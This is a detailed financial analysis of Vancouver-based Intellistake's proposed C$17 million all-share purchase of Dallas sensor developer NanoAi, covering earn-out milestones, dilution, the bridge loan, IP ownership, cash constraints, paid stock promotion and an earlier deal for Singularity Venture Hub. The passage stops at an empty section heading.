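# Intellistake's agreement to buy NanoAi for C$17 million in shares

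## The buyer, the target and the state of the deal

Intellistake Technologies is a small Vancouver technology company whose shares trade on the Canadian Securities Exchange (CSE) under the symbol ISTK. On August 4, 2026, it announced an agreement to buy NanoAi Technologies of Dallas, which is developing sensors to detect explosives, drugs and disease from the air. Intellistake would pay about C$17 million, entirely in new shares, on terms that depend on NanoAi's future contracts and revenue. It hopes to sell its software combined with NanoAi's devices in defence, health care and industry, according to BetaKit's *Intellistake to acquire Dallas-based NanoAi for $17 million in stock*.

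The sale has not gone through. The two companies signed a binding definitive agreement on August 3, but ownership passes only at closing, once the agreement's conditions are met. On October 22, Intellistake (2026) still called the acquisition "proposed" and warned that it might not complete on the current terms, or at all. Five days later, Intellistake (2026) launched a new website and brand identity built around NanoAi's detection technology, so it now presents itself to investors using a sensor it does not own. No closing, amendment or termination appears to have been reported by early December.

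Whether the deal is late depends on which account of the timetable is right. On August 11, Intellistake (2026) gave a target of closing 60 days from the definitive agreement, which would have been October 2. BetaKit reports that the 60 days start only after the checks on NanoAi's accounts and intellectual property are complete, as does Sterling (2026) in *NanoAi’s First Standoff Explosive Test Result, and Intellistake’s Unclosed Deal*, an article on the investor-news site AktieGo. The later start is probably correct, since both writers drew on the original August 4 announcement. If so, the deal has no fixed closing date and has not missed a deadline.

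### A company that has changed its business before

Intellistake traded as LOOPShare until 2021, when it became The Good Flour Corp. and went into gluten-free flour. On July 4, 2025, it announced that it had completed a change of business from food manufacturing to "decentralized artificial intelligence" and blockchain operations (Intellistake, 2025). Its shares began trading under the new name and the symbol ISTK on July 9.

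Decentralized AI is a loose term for AI services that run on many independent operators' computers rather than in one large provider's data centres, and that are usually paid for with a crypto token. Intellistake's main presence in this field was a validator, a computer that checks and records transactions on a blockchain, which is a ledger that many computers share. A validator's operator deposits tokens and earns tokens in return. In August 2025 Intellistake began letting outsiders assign their holdings of a token called FET to its validator. Intellistake (2025) acknowledged in an update that month that its blockchain businesses had not yet brought in any revenue. The company also ruled out manufacturing hardware, but it meant the machines that run such networks, not sensors.

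Intellistake (2026) reviewed its first year in a release dated June 11, 2026, just before it turned to defence, which the release does not mention. By then, the validator was backed by 1.97 million FET. The company had delivered a system of AI agents to PowerBank Corporation, which brought its first revenue from a business customer. It had invested US$150,000 in ST0x, which is building a way to trade listed shares as blockchain tokens, and US$500,000 in Orbit AI, which wants to run AI computing on satellites. It had also agreed to buy Singularity Venture Hub, a digital-asset firm, but the purchase was still waiting on an audit.

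Intellistake added two more lines of business in July. On July 2 Intellistake (2026) opened Austen, a tool that generates written content in a customer's own style, to outside testers. On July 22 Intellistake (2026) announced full ownership of Gravity, a technology for prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if a stated event happens. In support, the company cited trading across the whole market of US$44.8 billion in June 2026, up 75% on May. Thirteen days later it announced the NanoAi deal and, as BetaKit noted, cited the US government's trillion-dollar defence budget. Morningstar's *Intellistake Technologies Corp* profile puts the staff at 17, and neither market figure helps an investor much in judging how much business a company of that size could win.

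In June, the standard paragraph in Intellistake's releases described the company as trying to connect "emerging decentralized networks" with industry. By August 11, the company had changed the phrase to "emerging technology networks" and added defence to the list of markets.

The acquisition arguably fits Intellistake's existing business in part. In *Intellistake to Acquire a Texas Startup Innovating AI-Powered Nanotechnology*, Thomas (2026) quotes Jason Dussault, Intellistake's chief executive, arguing that the company already builds software that gathers data from many sources and passes it to decision-makers, and that sensor readings are one more kind of data. The article also describes a proposal to use blockchain to keep a tamper-proof record of what each sensor detected, which could help police show a chain of custody. The idea is coherent, and the PowerBank contract is some evidence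 that Intellistake can deliver working software to a customer. But the only sensing in the June account of the business is satellite remote sensing, which belongs to Orbit AI, not Intellistake. Intellistake reported no military buyer then and no threat-detection work of its own, so the skills needed for defence work would have to come largely from NanoAi.

### Why a small company can pay in shares

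A listing makes an all-share offer practical. Any company can issue new shares to a seller, but shares in an unlisted company are hard to value and harder to sell. Shares on the CSE, an exchange that caters mostly to small and young companies, have a public price every trading day and a pool of possible buyers, so a seller can treat them as close to money once any resale restrictions end. The buyer keeps its cash, but each existing share represents a smaller fraction of the company once the new shares are issued. This sale cannot close if the CSE objects.

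NanoAi's owners are agreeing to take payment in shares whose price could change sharply between the signing of the contract and the day they are free to sell. Intellistake's stock closed at C$3.18 on November 3, 2025, according to the quotation attached to an Intellistake (2025) release from the next day. On August 11, 2026, a week after the NanoAi announcement, it closed at C$0.57, a fall of 82% in about nine months. The owner of a large block might not have been able to sell all of it at the quoted price. Thomas reported on August 4 that the shares had risen 50% in a month but were still down on the year.

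At the August 11 price, Intellistake's 107,977,467 shares were worth about C$61.5 million. NanoAi, at C$17 million, is a big purchase for a company of that size.

### Craig Micklich and SOTECH Health

NanoAi's founder, chairman and chief executive is Craig Micklich, who spent 12 years as a US Navy SEAL. According to Intellistake's August 11 release, the fullest account of his career, he went to New Orleans after active duty with a small team that was among the first to arrive after Hurricane Katrina and helped rescue more than 800 people. He was also a managing director at Deutsche Bank and a senior vice president at Morgan Stanley, and founded Trident 183, a small business with official status as a disabled veteran's firm. He has a bachelor's degree in finance and an MBA. Intellistake says he saw the need for real-time detection of airborne threats while in the field and has led "the technology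 and business" since 2018.

In 2021 and early 2022, Micklich was publicly leading SOTECH Health, a Dallas startup working with the University of Texas at Dallas on a hand-held breath test for COVID-19. According to Government Technology's *Biotech Company and University Developing COVID Breath Test*, a reprint of a 2021 *Dallas Morning News* story, the device tested for a combination of volatile organic compounds rather than the virus itself. These are chemicals that evaporate easily and are found in breath, and the researchers took the combination as a marker of the body's response to infection. The company described the device as a quick way to screen people, with anyone it flagged going on to a proper diagnostic test. SOTECH had applied to the US Food and Drug Administration for emergency authorization and planned to sell to businesses first.

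By January 2022 the startup had a manufacturing partner, Phillips-Medisize, which designs and makes medical devices. The company announced that it had helped turn the breath test into a product ready for volume production (Phillips-Medisize, 2022). A person blew into a disposable mouthpiece for six seconds, and an electrochemical sensor analysed the sample and gave a result in under 30 seconds. The device also sent its readings to AI software in the cloud, which could map infections by area. Micklich talked then of using it at airports, stadiums and cruise lines, and of a check as quick as walking through a metal detector. The test was still awaiting authorization in the United States and approval in Canada, Britain and the European Union.

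Neither Intellistake nor NanoAi appears to have said publicly whether NanoAi is SOTECH under a new name. It may be, or it may be a successor that took over SOTECH's work. The NanoAi name was in use by June 2025, when Gentex, a maker of military helmets, named the company as a development partner. The firm links between NanoAi and SOTECH are the founder, the city and the technology. Intellistake presents a 2022 study of a COVID breath analyser, carried out with the University of Texas at Dallas and a hospital in Abu Dhabi, as a test of NanoAi's own core process. Shalini Prasad, a bioengineering professor at the same university, developed SOTECH's sensor there.

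The answer also matters for ownership of the technology. A company keeps its patents and licences when it changes its name, but a new company has to acquire them from the old one. If a university laboratory did the original research, the university may also have rights. Phillips-Medisize credited the sensor technology to Prasad and described SOTECH as the owner of the "sensor and AI IP" behind the software, but this does not establish who owns what today. One closing condition is that Intellistake verify NanoAi's title to its intellectual property. This history makes that check more important than it is in many acquisitions, where it is routine. Publishing the result would also clarify the corporate lineage.

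### The Analyzer and the standoff sensor

NanoAi is working on two products at different stages, and coverage of the deal has tended to treat them as one. The older is the NanoAi Analyzer, a portable device that screens a sample of air. In its launch announcement, NanoAi Technologies advertised it for detecting viruses, industrial chemicals, illegal drugs and explosives, and pictured it in hospitals, at airports and at borders. Intellistake says the Analyzer has undergone more than 60,000 validation tests, each giving a result in about 30 seconds. But these were tests for infection, and Sterling points out that none involved explosives.

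The newer product is a standoff sensor, designed to identify a substance from a distance. Screening usually requires someone to touch the object or get near it, which is dangerous if the object might be a bomb. At an airport, for example, an officer wipes a bag with a swab and feeds the swab into a machine. Often that machine is an ion mobility spectrometer, which gives the molecules in a sample an electric charge and identifies them by how fast they drift through a gas. NanoAi wants to put its sensor on helmets, drones, robots and vehicles, or in a fixed position such as an entryway, so that nobody has to approach a suspect package. Standoff detectors already exist, according to BetaKit.

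Some of the confusion between the products comes from the definition of "standoff". BetaKit defines standoff devices as ones that identify substances without physical contact, and Thomas describes the Analyzer as featuring standoff detection. By that definition, almost any instrument that samples air would qualify, including one held a few inches from its target. Distance makes detection hard because the surrounding air dilutes a substance before it reaches a sensor across a room. In SOTECH's breath test, by contrast, a person blew directly into the device. Pulse 2.0's *Why Intellistake Is Buying NanoAi For Approximately C$17 Million* distinguishes the two products, describing the Analyzer as a device that NanoAi has developed and the standoff technology as something to build into other equipment.

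The defence plans rest chiefly on NanoAi's standoff sensor. According to Sterling, NanoAi had shown standoff detection only in small-scale laboratory trials before October 2026. It began testing the sensor against a first explosive on October 8 and had moved on to a second by October 22. Intellistake said that day that NanoAi's technology was still in active development and not yet in commercial use.

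## What the August 2026 agreement pays and requires

Intellistake would buy all of NanoAi's securities with 34,106,412 of its own shares at C$0.50 each, according to Pulse 2.0. The total is C$17,053,206, which headlines round to C$17 million. The C$0.50 is a deemed price, meaning the two companies set it in the contract and it doesn't change with the market. The number of shares is also fixed, so the actual value of the payment depends on Intellistake's share price.

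It has moved a lot:

| Date in 2026 | Price per share | Value of 34,106,412 shares |
| --- | --- | --- |
| June 30 | C$0.26 | C$8.9 million |
| August 3 (deemed price) | C$0.50 | C$17.1 million |
| August 10 | C$0.52 | C$17.7 million |
| August 11 | C$0.57 | C$19.4 million |
| Mid-November | about US$0.22 | US$7.6 million |

The June price is from Google Finance, and the August market prices are the closing prices printed with copies of Intellistake releases. For November, Equibles' *ISTKF · Intellistake Technologies Corp. · Short Volume*, a page of market data, put the whole company at US$33.17 million, or about US$0.22 a share. At that price, NanoAi's owners would receive shares worth a little over C$10 million, well short of the headline C$17 million. Five weeks before the announcement, the same shares would have been worth even less.

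The agreement fixes the number of shares, which protects Intellistake's existing shareholders from extra dilution if the stock falls. If it had promised C$17 million in value, Intellistake would have needed to issue about 65.6 million shares at the June 30 price, almost twice as many. The sellers bear any fall in the share price and benefit from any rise.

Intellistake may record yet another price in its accounts. The company reports under international accounting standards, which require a buyer to record an acquisition at fair value on the day it takes control. The fair value would depend on the share price at closing and an estimate of how likely NanoAi is to meet its targets.

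### How much of the company the sellers would own

The stock-quotation service Stockwatch listed Intellistake as having 107,977,467 shares on August 11. The new shares would raise that to 142,083,879, and NanoAi's owners would hold 24.0% of the total.

The August count is probably out of date. Stockwatch printed the same number beside a release of December 10, 2025, in which Intellistake (2025) reported receiving C$2,171,714 since October from the exercise of warrants. A warrant is a right to buy a new share from the company at a set price, so every exercise adds to the number of shares. The total is unlikely to have stayed exactly the same for the next eight months. Equibles gives 148,206,002 shares, and the market value that Google Finance showed for June 30 implies nearly the same number. With that count, the sellers' stake would be 18.7%. Google Finance has also shown totals of 131.18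 million in April and 126.05 million in September, which would each put the stake at about 21%.

If the count of 148 million is right, Intellistake's market value on August 11 was about C$84.5 million rather than C$61.5 million, and NanoAi is a somewhat smaller purchase relative to Intellistake's size than it first appears. Other share issues could shrink the sellers' percentage further. Intellistake's *Management's Discussion & Analysis* (2026), a commentary on its accounts from March, lists among the company's risks that it will keep selling securities to fund operations and acquisitions, which will dilute current shareholders. NanoAi's owners will face the same risk once they hold Intellistake stock.

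### Milestones, vesting, escrow and resale

The 24% and 19% figures hold only if the sellers earn every share. Sterling reports that the shares are subject to performance-based vesting milestones and to escrow and trading restrictions.

A performance milestone is a target, here for the contracts or revenue that NanoAi brings in. When NanoAi meets one, a batch of shares vests, meaning the seller's right to them becomes unconditional. In escrow, an independent agent holds the shares and releases them on agreed dates or events. For instance, under the schedule that Canadian regulators apply to insiders of many small companies going public, a holder gets 10% at listing and another 15% every six months for three years. A trading restriction bars the owner from selling shares for a time, even after receiving them. A NanoAi shareholder could therefore have earned a share and still be unable to sell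 it for months or years. Sterling gives no schedule for the escrow or the trading restrictions.

These limits matter because Intellistake's shares trade thinly. Google Finance showed average trading of 49,660 shares a day on the CSE at the end of June, and Equibles showed 63,800 a day in the United States over the three months to mid-November. At those rates, the number of shares NanoAi's owners could receive would take about 300 trading days, or 14 months, to change hands. If the owners all tried to sell at once, they would probably drive the price down for themselves and other shareholders.

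The timing of the share issue is less clear. BetaKit reports that Intellistake will issue the stock based on the milestones, which suggests that it will issue each batch only after NanoAi meets a target. Sterling's wording is also consistent with Intellistake issuing all the shares at closing and holding them back until they vest. In that case the share count would rise by the full amount at closing, and the sellers might be able to vote shares they had not yet earned, depending on the contract. If Intellistake issues the shares in batches, existing shareholders will be diluted only as NanoAi meets its targets. If NanoAi earned half the shares, its owners would hold between 10% and 14% of Intellistake, depending on which count of existing shares is right.

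Neither Sterling nor Pulse 2.0 gives the size of the targets, the deadlines for meeting them, or what the sellers keep if NanoAi falls short. Sellers usually forfeit unvested shares in that case, but a contract can allow partial vesting for a near miss, extend the deadline, or release all the shares if someone else buys the company. Canadian companies generally have to file material contracts on SEDAR+, the public database of securities filings, though they can black out commercially sensitive terms. A filed copy of this agreement would be the best place to look for the numbers.

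Whether the price is cautious or generous depends on those numbers. If all the shares vested once NanoAi had made C$2 million in sales, Intellistake would have paid about C$8.50 in stock, at the deemed price, for each dollar of sales. If the threshold were C$20 million, it would have paid about C$0.85.

The definition of a contract matters almost as much, because a signed contract can be worth far less than its headline value. US government agencies often sign agreements with a high ceiling and a small guaranteed minimum, then place orders as needed. The sellers could receive shares long before much money arrived if a milestone counted the ceiling, but would have to wait for orders if it counted only revenue. A small paid research project might also count as a contract, and could be much easier to win than a purchase order for a company whose technology is not yet in commercial use.

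### How the payment divides the risk

Buyers and sellers often use an earn-out, a price that depends on later results, when they cannot agree on what a young company is worth. NanoAi's owners presumably expect large sales, but Intellistake's shareholders have little commercial evidence to judge that by. Under these terms, the shareholders do not have to pay the full price in advance. If NanoAi never wins a customer, its owners should receive few or no shares, unless the milestones are very easy.

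The protection covers shares but not cash. Intellistake also plans to lend NanoAi up to US$1.3 million before closing, and after closing it would have to fund a subsidiary that is still developing its main product. Intellistake would not get that money back if milestones were missed, so existing shareholders could lose a substantial amount on the acquisition even if they avoided most of the dilution.

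The sellers face greater and more varied risks. They would give up all of NanoAi at closing in return for shares they might never earn and whose market price nobody can predict. They would also lose control of NanoAi's budget, so they could miss their targets through no fault of their own if Intellistake ran short of cash and cut engineering or sales staff. Earn-out contracts often address this by requiring the buyer to fund the business to an agreed level or run it in good faith. It is important for NanoAi shareholders to know whether this contract has such a clause.

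Targets based on contracts and revenue can also hurt both sides, because they reward early sales, and the quickest sale may not be the best use of a small engineering team. The Analyzer is further along than the standoff sensor, so selling Analyzers could be the faster way to earn the shares, even though Intellistake has built its defence plans around the sensor. Separate targets for the two products would reduce the incentive to favour the Analyzer.

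### Two seats on Intellistake's board

Micklich and a second NanoAi nominee would join Intellistake's board at closing, whether or not NanoAi had met a milestone by then. This would give the sellers some say over the budget on which their payment depends. The two would also bring knowledge of the sensor business, which the company has lacked.

The board seats also create a conflict of interest. Someone at Intellistake has to decide whether NanoAi has met a target, and two of the directors could gain shares if it has. Intellistake is a British Columbia company, and provincial law generally requires directors to disclose a material interest in a contract and abstain from voting on it. An outside accountant's certificate would be a simple further safeguard for the revenue targets.

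Canadian securities law generally presumes that a holder with more than 20% of the votes can materially affect control of a company, and it treats people who act together as one group. Together, NanoAi's owners would hold more than 20% by the Stockwatch count and just under 20% by the Equibles count. But they may well not act together, in which case the split of NanoAi's ownership between Micklich and others would matter more than the total.

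### The conditions for closing

In its August 11 release, Intellistake (2026) listed four conditions for completion: satisfactory due diligence, an audit of NanoAi's financial statements, a minimum cash balance at Intellistake, and no objection from the CSE. On October 22 it said that completion still depended on the conditions announced in August.

Due diligence is the buyer's inspection of what it is buying, including contracts, debts, staff and legal disputes. Intellistake singles out legal title to NanoAi's intellectual property, which the University of Texas at Dallas's part in the research could complicate. The August 11 release describes the sensor as "proprietary" but names no patent. Micklich co-authored the 2022 breath study, but co-authoring a paper does not make someone the owner of a patent. Under US law, an invention initially belongs to the people who conceived it. University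 researchers usually have to assign their inventions to their employer, and in the University of Texas System the Board of Regents is normally the owner on record.

NanoAi could still have good rights to the sensor. If the inventors or the university assigned the patents to NanoAi, Intellistake would acquire them with the company. If the university kept the patents and licensed them to NanoAi, NanoAi's rights would depend on the licence terms. A licence for medical breath tests might not cover explosives, and a non-exclusive one would let the university license a competitor. Some licences also require the owner's consent when the licensee changes hands. Joint ownership would be awkward because under US law each co-owner can use or license a patent without the other's permission unless they have agreed otherwise.

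When a federal grant pays for a university invention, the US government normally gets a free licence to use it, or to have others use it on the government's behalf. If that licence covered this sensor, NanoAi would have less leverage over the government, the customer it most wants. The standoff sensor may also depend on later inventions, with different owners from those behind the breath test, so Intellistake needs to check the rights to both.

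The US Patent and Trademark Office keeps a public register of patent assignments, searchable by owner. Entries for NanoAi, SOTECH Health and the Board of Regents would show who holds recorded title, although companies often leave licences unrecorded. According to Sterling, the first instalment of the bridge loan falls due only after Intellistake has verified title and the CSE has raised no objection, so payment may be an indirect sign that title has been verified.

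The purchase is conditional on an audit of NanoAi's accounts. Intellistake is buying the company rather than selected assets, so it would take on NanoAi's debts and any claims against it. An audit gives some assurance that the accounts show those debts properly. It would also provide a reliable starting point for measuring the revenue on which the sellers' shares depend. The audit could take a while. In January, Intellistake (2026) announced that the CSE had approved the closing of its Singularity Venture Hub purchase, but that deal was still waiting on an audit in June.

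Intellistake must maintain a cash balance of at least $2 million, presumably in Canadian dollars, the currency of its accounts. The condition mainly protects NanoAi's owners, who would otherwise risk handing their company to a buyer that could not afford to develop it. This protection is modest because a balance on closing day does not guarantee funding for the following year.

The agreement requires that the CSE not object to the deal. The exchange reviews large share issues by its listed companies, including the price of the new shares and whether shareholders must vote. It may also consider whether buying a sensor developer amounts to another change of business, little more than a year after Intellistake moved from flour to AI. The CSE does not test the technology, so its consent would not be evidence that the sensor works.

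Intellistake introduced its list of conditions with the word "including", so the contract may contain others, and US approval is an obvious possibility. A US committee can review foreign purchases of American companies on national security grounds, and a company registered with the State Department as a maker of defence goods must give 60 days' notice before a sale to a foreign owner. Neither rule necessarily applies to NanoAi, but Intellistake is a Canadian company buying an American developer of military sensors, and it should be able to tell its shareholders whether it has checked.

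### When the 60 days begin

Intellistake's conduct since August supports the later start date for the 60-day closing period. Its August 11 wording put the closing target at October 2, but its October 22 update on the deal mentioned neither a missed target nor an extension. The August 11 wording was probably a careless shortening of the original terms.

Sterling starts counting the 60 days only once all the closing conditions are met. If the last condition was met on December 5, 2026, the 60 days would end on February 3, 2027.

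Even that date would only be a target. Acquisition contracts usually include an outside date, after which either party can withdraw from an unfinished deal, but Sterling does not mention one. The deal may have to close sooner, since Intellistake sized the bridge loan to cover only six months of NanoAi's costs.

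## The loan, the cash balance and paid promotion

The bridge loan is meant to keep NanoAi running until Intellistake owns it. Intellistake agreed in August to lend up to US$1.3 million at 10% annual interest, repayable after one year. According to Pulse 2.0, the money is for six months of corporate and development costs. That implies NanoAi needs about US$217,000 a month.

Sterling reports that Intellistake must pay NanoAi the first US$300,000 of the loan within two business days after the CSE has raised no objection and Intellistake has verified title to the intellectual property. Intellistake would then lend US$200,000 a month for five months, as long as NanoAi met targets in an agreed work plan. These targets are separate from the contract and revenue milestones for the sellers' shares, and presumably concern engineering progress. If NanoAi missed the first target, Intellistake could stop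 lending with US$300,000 at risk. If NanoAi drew every instalment on time and repaid everything a year after the first instalment, simple interest would come to about US$105,000.

It is unclear whether Intellistake has lent anything yet. Sterling found no figure for the amount lent in the company's releases up to mid-October. The October 15 release still listed the title check and the CSE's consent as conditions for closing. If both were outstanding, no instalment was due, and NanoAi was paying for its October explosive tests with other money. But this is weak evidence that nothing had been lent, because companies often repeat standard conditions after meeting some of them, and a lender can choose to pay early.

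### If the purchase fails

If the deal closes, NanoAi becomes a subsidiary of Intellistake and the loan cancels out in the group's combined accounts. If the deal fails, NanoAi would normally still owe the principal and interest, about US$1.4 million, when the loan matures. The contract might require earlier repayment if either side ends the deal, but Sterling and Pulse 2.0 mention no such term. NanoAi has no product in commercial use, so it would probably need a new investor or another buyer to repay the loan.

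Intellistake would have some protection because NanoAi is to sign a general security agreement, which gives a lender a claim on essentially all of a borrower's property and usually lets the lender take and sell it after a default. NanoAi's most valuable property is probably its sensor technology. If the University of Texas owns the patents, however, Intellistake's claim would cover only NanoAi's licence to them, which the university might be entitled to cancel. The claim could also rank behind that of an earlier lender.

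Intellistake's own borrowing shows how such a loan can end. An unrelated lender had agreed to lend it up to C$1.25 million, also at 10% but unsecured, due on July 31, 2025. A month before it was due, the two restructured the loan as a debenture that the lender could convert into Intellistake shares and warrants at C$0.155 a unit. They also extended the maturity date to June 2028, according to Intellistake's March 2026 commentary on its accounts. If NanoAi could not repay, Intellistake might likewise have to wait longer or accept a minority stake in NanoAi instead of cash.

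### How much cash Intellistake has

On December 31, 2025, Intellistake had C$5,859,132 in cash, up from C$97,937 a year earlier. Most of the increase came from selling shares and investors exercising warrants. The commentary lists total liabilities of C$2,654,127, but this seems to cover only debts due within a year. Subtracting shareholders' equity from total assets gives total liabilities of about C$3.9 million.

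The company also held 969,145 FET tokens of its own. Outsiders owned the other million or so staked with its validator. Total assets were C$7.56 million, and according to the commentary, digital currencies were worth less than financial investments, so the company's tokens were probably worth less than C$750,000. Intellistake could sell them to raise cash, but their price is volatile.

Its technology business had barely begun to earn money:

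| Quarter ended | Technology revenue | Net loss, including the flour business | Cash used in operations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| September 30, 2025 | none | C$3.17 million | US$1.91 million |
| December 31, 2025 | C$281 | C$4.81 million | US$1.51 million |
| March 31, 2026 | C$46,410 | C$3.17 million | US$1.25 million |

The revenue and losses come from Intellistake's commentary and Google Finance, and the cash figures come from Weiss Ratings. Weiss Ratings does not label its currency, but the losses it reports for the two 2025 quarters are about 72% of the Canadian figures, so its figures are probably in US dollars. The C$281 came from the company's first rewards for depositing tokens. The losses are larger than the cash spent partly because they include stock options, which added C$1.8 million to the December quarter's loss without using any cash.

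In the March commentary, Intellistake warned that its losses "cast significant doubt" on its ability to continue as a going concern, meaning to keep operating and pay its debts as they fall due. It also said it had enough cash for the next 12 months at its current level of operations. Both statements can be true, since the warning concerns a company that depends on raising more money, and the 12-month assessment came five months before the NanoAi agreement. But the assessment relied on a forecast of C$3.12 million in fixed spending for the year, and operations used C$1.75 million in the March quarter alone, at the rough rate of C$1.40 to the US dollar used for all conversions here.

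Nearly half of that outflow came from changes in items such as unpaid bills and money owed by customers. That part may not recur, and without it the outflow would have been about C$0.9 million. According to Weiss Ratings, cash fell by US$0.8 million over the quarter, which would have left about C$4.7 million on March 31. If Intellistake then spent between C$0.9 million and C$1.75 million a quarter, it would have had C$1.2 million to C$2.9 million at the end of September, not counting any new funding or any loans to NanoAi.

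This is uncomfortably close to the $2 million in cash that Intellistake must maintain for the deal to close. Its August 11 release does not name the currency, but Sterling marks the loan and marketing budgets as US dollars and leaves this sum unmarked, which suggests it is in Canadian dollars. If the minimum is in US dollars, it is about C$2.8 million, almost all of the higher estimate.

The full loan would take another C$1.8 million. Even on the higher estimate, Intellistake had only about C$0.9 million above a Canadian-dollar minimum at the end of September, enough to cover its running costs for roughly one more quarter. It would probably need new money to lend NanoAi the full amount and still meet the condition, though NanoAi's owners could agree to waive the condition.

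Intellistake may have raised some money in the spring. It had 131,179,750 shares on March 2 and about 17 million more by the end of June. The number of shares reserved for warrants, options and similar rights fell from about 92.2 million in March to 70.5 million in late November. Investors probably exercised warrants, which would have brought in cash, or converted the debenture, which would have removed a debt without bringing in any.

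There is little sign that Intellistake has sold shares since August. The CSE's page for the company listed about the same number of shares on November 23 as at the end of June. Intellistake could still have borrowed money or sold tokens.

The company's annual accounts to June 30, 2026 should settle much of this. Canadian rules give small listed companies 120 days to file audited annual accounts, so these were due on October 28, which is also the results date listed in Stock Analysis' *Intellistake Technologies Corp. (ISTKF)*. They are the first place to check for the cash balance, any new going-concern note and any loan made to NanoAi before the accounts came out.

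### The promotion contracts

Intellistake has also committed money to advertising itself to investors. When it announced the deal on August 4, it disclosed a contract worth up to US$30,000 with Think Ink Marketing, a California firm, starting on July 31. It also agreed to pay Freedom Financial Research US$125,000 for a 30-day email campaign. On October 8, when it announced the start of NanoAi's explosive tests, it disclosed another Think Ink contract, worth up to US$400,000 over 12 months. This contract covers online advertisements, YouTube videos, social media and email newsletters meant to raise awareness of the company and its securities.

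Together the contracts could cost US$555,000 (roughly C$777,000), about 43% of the maximum loan to NanoAi. That is 2.8 times the value of Intellistake's first business software contract, the C$278,000 agreement with PowerBank. The Think Ink figures are maximums, so the total may be lower. Intellistake disclosed that it paid no one in shares under these contracts and that the marketing firms are independent of it.

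The company used to spend much more on promotion. Advertising and marketing fees were C$1,676,375 in the December 2025 quarter. Intellistake attributed roughly C$2.1 million of its loss in the previous quarter to sales and marketing "related to stock promotion costs". By contrast, Google Finance shows C$54,860 of research and development in the March 2026 quarter. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the company has recorded software work under wages and consulting fees.

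Some of the money for promotion came from selling shares. In a 2025 release carried by Stockwatch, Intellistake said it would use part of the money from a share offering to pay Financial Star News, another marketing firm. That November, Intellistake agreed to pay the firm up to a fifth of the C$1.3 million it had just raised in a share sale, or $260,000, presumably in Canadian dollars. It also disclosed that Financial Star News owned 333,333 Intellistake shares, so the marketer stood to gain if the price rose.

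### Why companies pay for attention, and why regulators worry

This spending has an ordinary business case. Few professional analysts follow companies as small as Intellistake, and most investors will never hear of them without marketing. More interested buyers make shares easier to sell, which would help NanoAi's owners as well as existing shareholders. A higher share price also lets a company raise the same amount by issuing fewer shares.

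Warrants give Intellistake a more direct reason to want a higher share price. In September 2025 it issued 6,609,196 warrants, which have an exercise price of C$1.08 and expire in September 2028. If investors exercised them all, the company would receive C$7.1 million, more than its cash balance at the end of 2025. Investors have little reason to exercise them while the shares trade far below C$1.08.

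Advertising can raise a company's share price without improving its business. People who buy during a campaign can lose money when it ends and demand fades, while earlier holders have had a chance to sell to them. Small companies are more exposed because a modest number of new buyers can move a thinly traded stock. In *Canadian securities regulators caution issuers about problematic promotional activities*, the Canadian Securities Administrators (2018), the umbrella group for provincial and territorial regulators, warned companies against promotion that might artificially raise a share price or trading volume, or mislead investors. The regulators had seen unbalanced and unsupported claims, particularly among small companies, but said their expectations applied to every issuer.

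The British Columbia Securities Commission (2024), the regulator in Intellistake's home province, explains in *Questions to Ask Before Communicating to Potential Investors* that securities law can apply whether a company calls its campaign marketing, "raising awareness" or "educating the market". Provincial law requires promotional material issued on a company's behalf to state this clearly. The CSE also expects listed companies to announce the terms on which they hire promoters, so Intellistake's releases identify the marketing firms, their services and fees, and whether they receive shares. US law separately requires anyone a company pays to publicize its shares to disclose the payment and the amount.

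These disclosures help investors judge how much weight to give a recommendation, since a newsletter the company paid for can look like independent research. The announcements also help investors and regulators see whether a jump in the share price coincided with a campaign. No regulator appears to have accused Intellistake or its marketers of breaking these rules.

In the summer of 2025, Freedom Financial News sent a promotional email titled *One Tiny Company Just Got a $90M Brain*, which discloses at the start that it is distributed on Intellistake's behalf. The "brain" is an adviser who, according to the email, manages US$90 million in digital assets, so the figure is not money that Intellistake had received. The email urges readers to "pay attention and invest accordingly".

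The disclaimer below the sales pitch says another firm paid Freedom Financial Research $90,000 on Intellistake's behalf for a one-month campaign, and it calls the publisher "extremely biased". It also says Intellistake had not yet developed its AI agents and had no customers, important facts that someone who read only the sales pitch would have missed.

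## The earlier share deal for Singularity Venture Hub

The adviser in that email was probably Mario Casiraghi, founder of Singularity Venture Hub (SVH), a digital-asset firm. Intellistake signed a contract to buy SVH, also entirely for shares, seven months before it signed with NanoAi. The CSE approved the purchase, but it had not been completed when Intellistake last reported on it in June 2026.

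### From supplier to takeover target

Intellistake said in November 2025 that SVH is a Cayman Islands company with one business in the Cook Islands and another in Switzerland. SVH advises blockchain startups, and trades and stores tokens for clients. Casiraghi is also group chief financial officer of the SingularityNET Foundation, which belongs to the alliance behind FET, the token Intellistake's validator uses.

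Intellistake and SVH signed an exclusive partnership on July 16, 2025, a week after Intellistake's shares began trading as ISTK. SVH would run Intellistake's digital-asset operations, custody and treasury, according to Invezz's *Intellistake announces exclusive partnership with Singularity Venture Hub* (2025). Casiraghi joined Intellistake's advisory board a week later. SVH was also expected to provide the token trading and treasury services that Intellistake had agreed to sell to PowerBank, for fees that included 15% of net trading profits, according to Intellistake's *Management's Discussion & Analysis* (2026).

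Intellistake therefore already had SVH's services. Buying the firm would add its staff, its income from other clients and its regulatory status. Intellistake's releases refer to Swiss licensing for trading and custody, but the March 2026 commentary describes a narrower status, with the Swiss business as an affiliate of So-FIT, a body that supervises financial firms' compliance with anti-money-laundering law. This supervision does not test whether a firm is financially sound.

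On October 1, 2025, Intellistake (2025) announced a non-binding letter of intent to buy all of SVH for about C$25 million in shares (14,044,943 shares at C$1.78 each). The companies aimed to sign a binding contract within about 45 days and close within another 60, by mid-January. In the same release, Intellistake disclosed a 12-month contract worth up to US$300,000 with Think Ink, the marketing firm it hired again around the NanoAi deal.

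Intellistake promoted SVH by citing US$90 million in assets under management and a US$250 million valuation for the projects SVH had advised. Neither figure measures what SVH itself was worth. A manager earns fees on its clients' assets but does not own them. The US$250 million was the combined "fully diluted" value of SVH's clients, which usually means a token's price multiplied by all the tokens that could ever exist. Intellistake cautioned that the US$250 million figure dated from July 2025, at the peak of the crypto market. By June 2026, the company had added the same caution to the US$90 million figure.

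Intellistake did not disclose SVH's revenue or profit when it announced the deal. If SVH earned 1% a year on the assets it managed, C$25 million would have been about 20 times its annual fees. The real multiple could be much higher or lower, and an audit would have given investors their first reliable numbers.

The companies took 12 weeks to reach a binding agreement. Intellistake (2025) announced it on December 24, a day after signing, with the price and number of shares unchanged. Casiraghi would become a director and president of Intellistake at closing, which the companies planned for no later than January 30, 2026.

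### The unfinished audit

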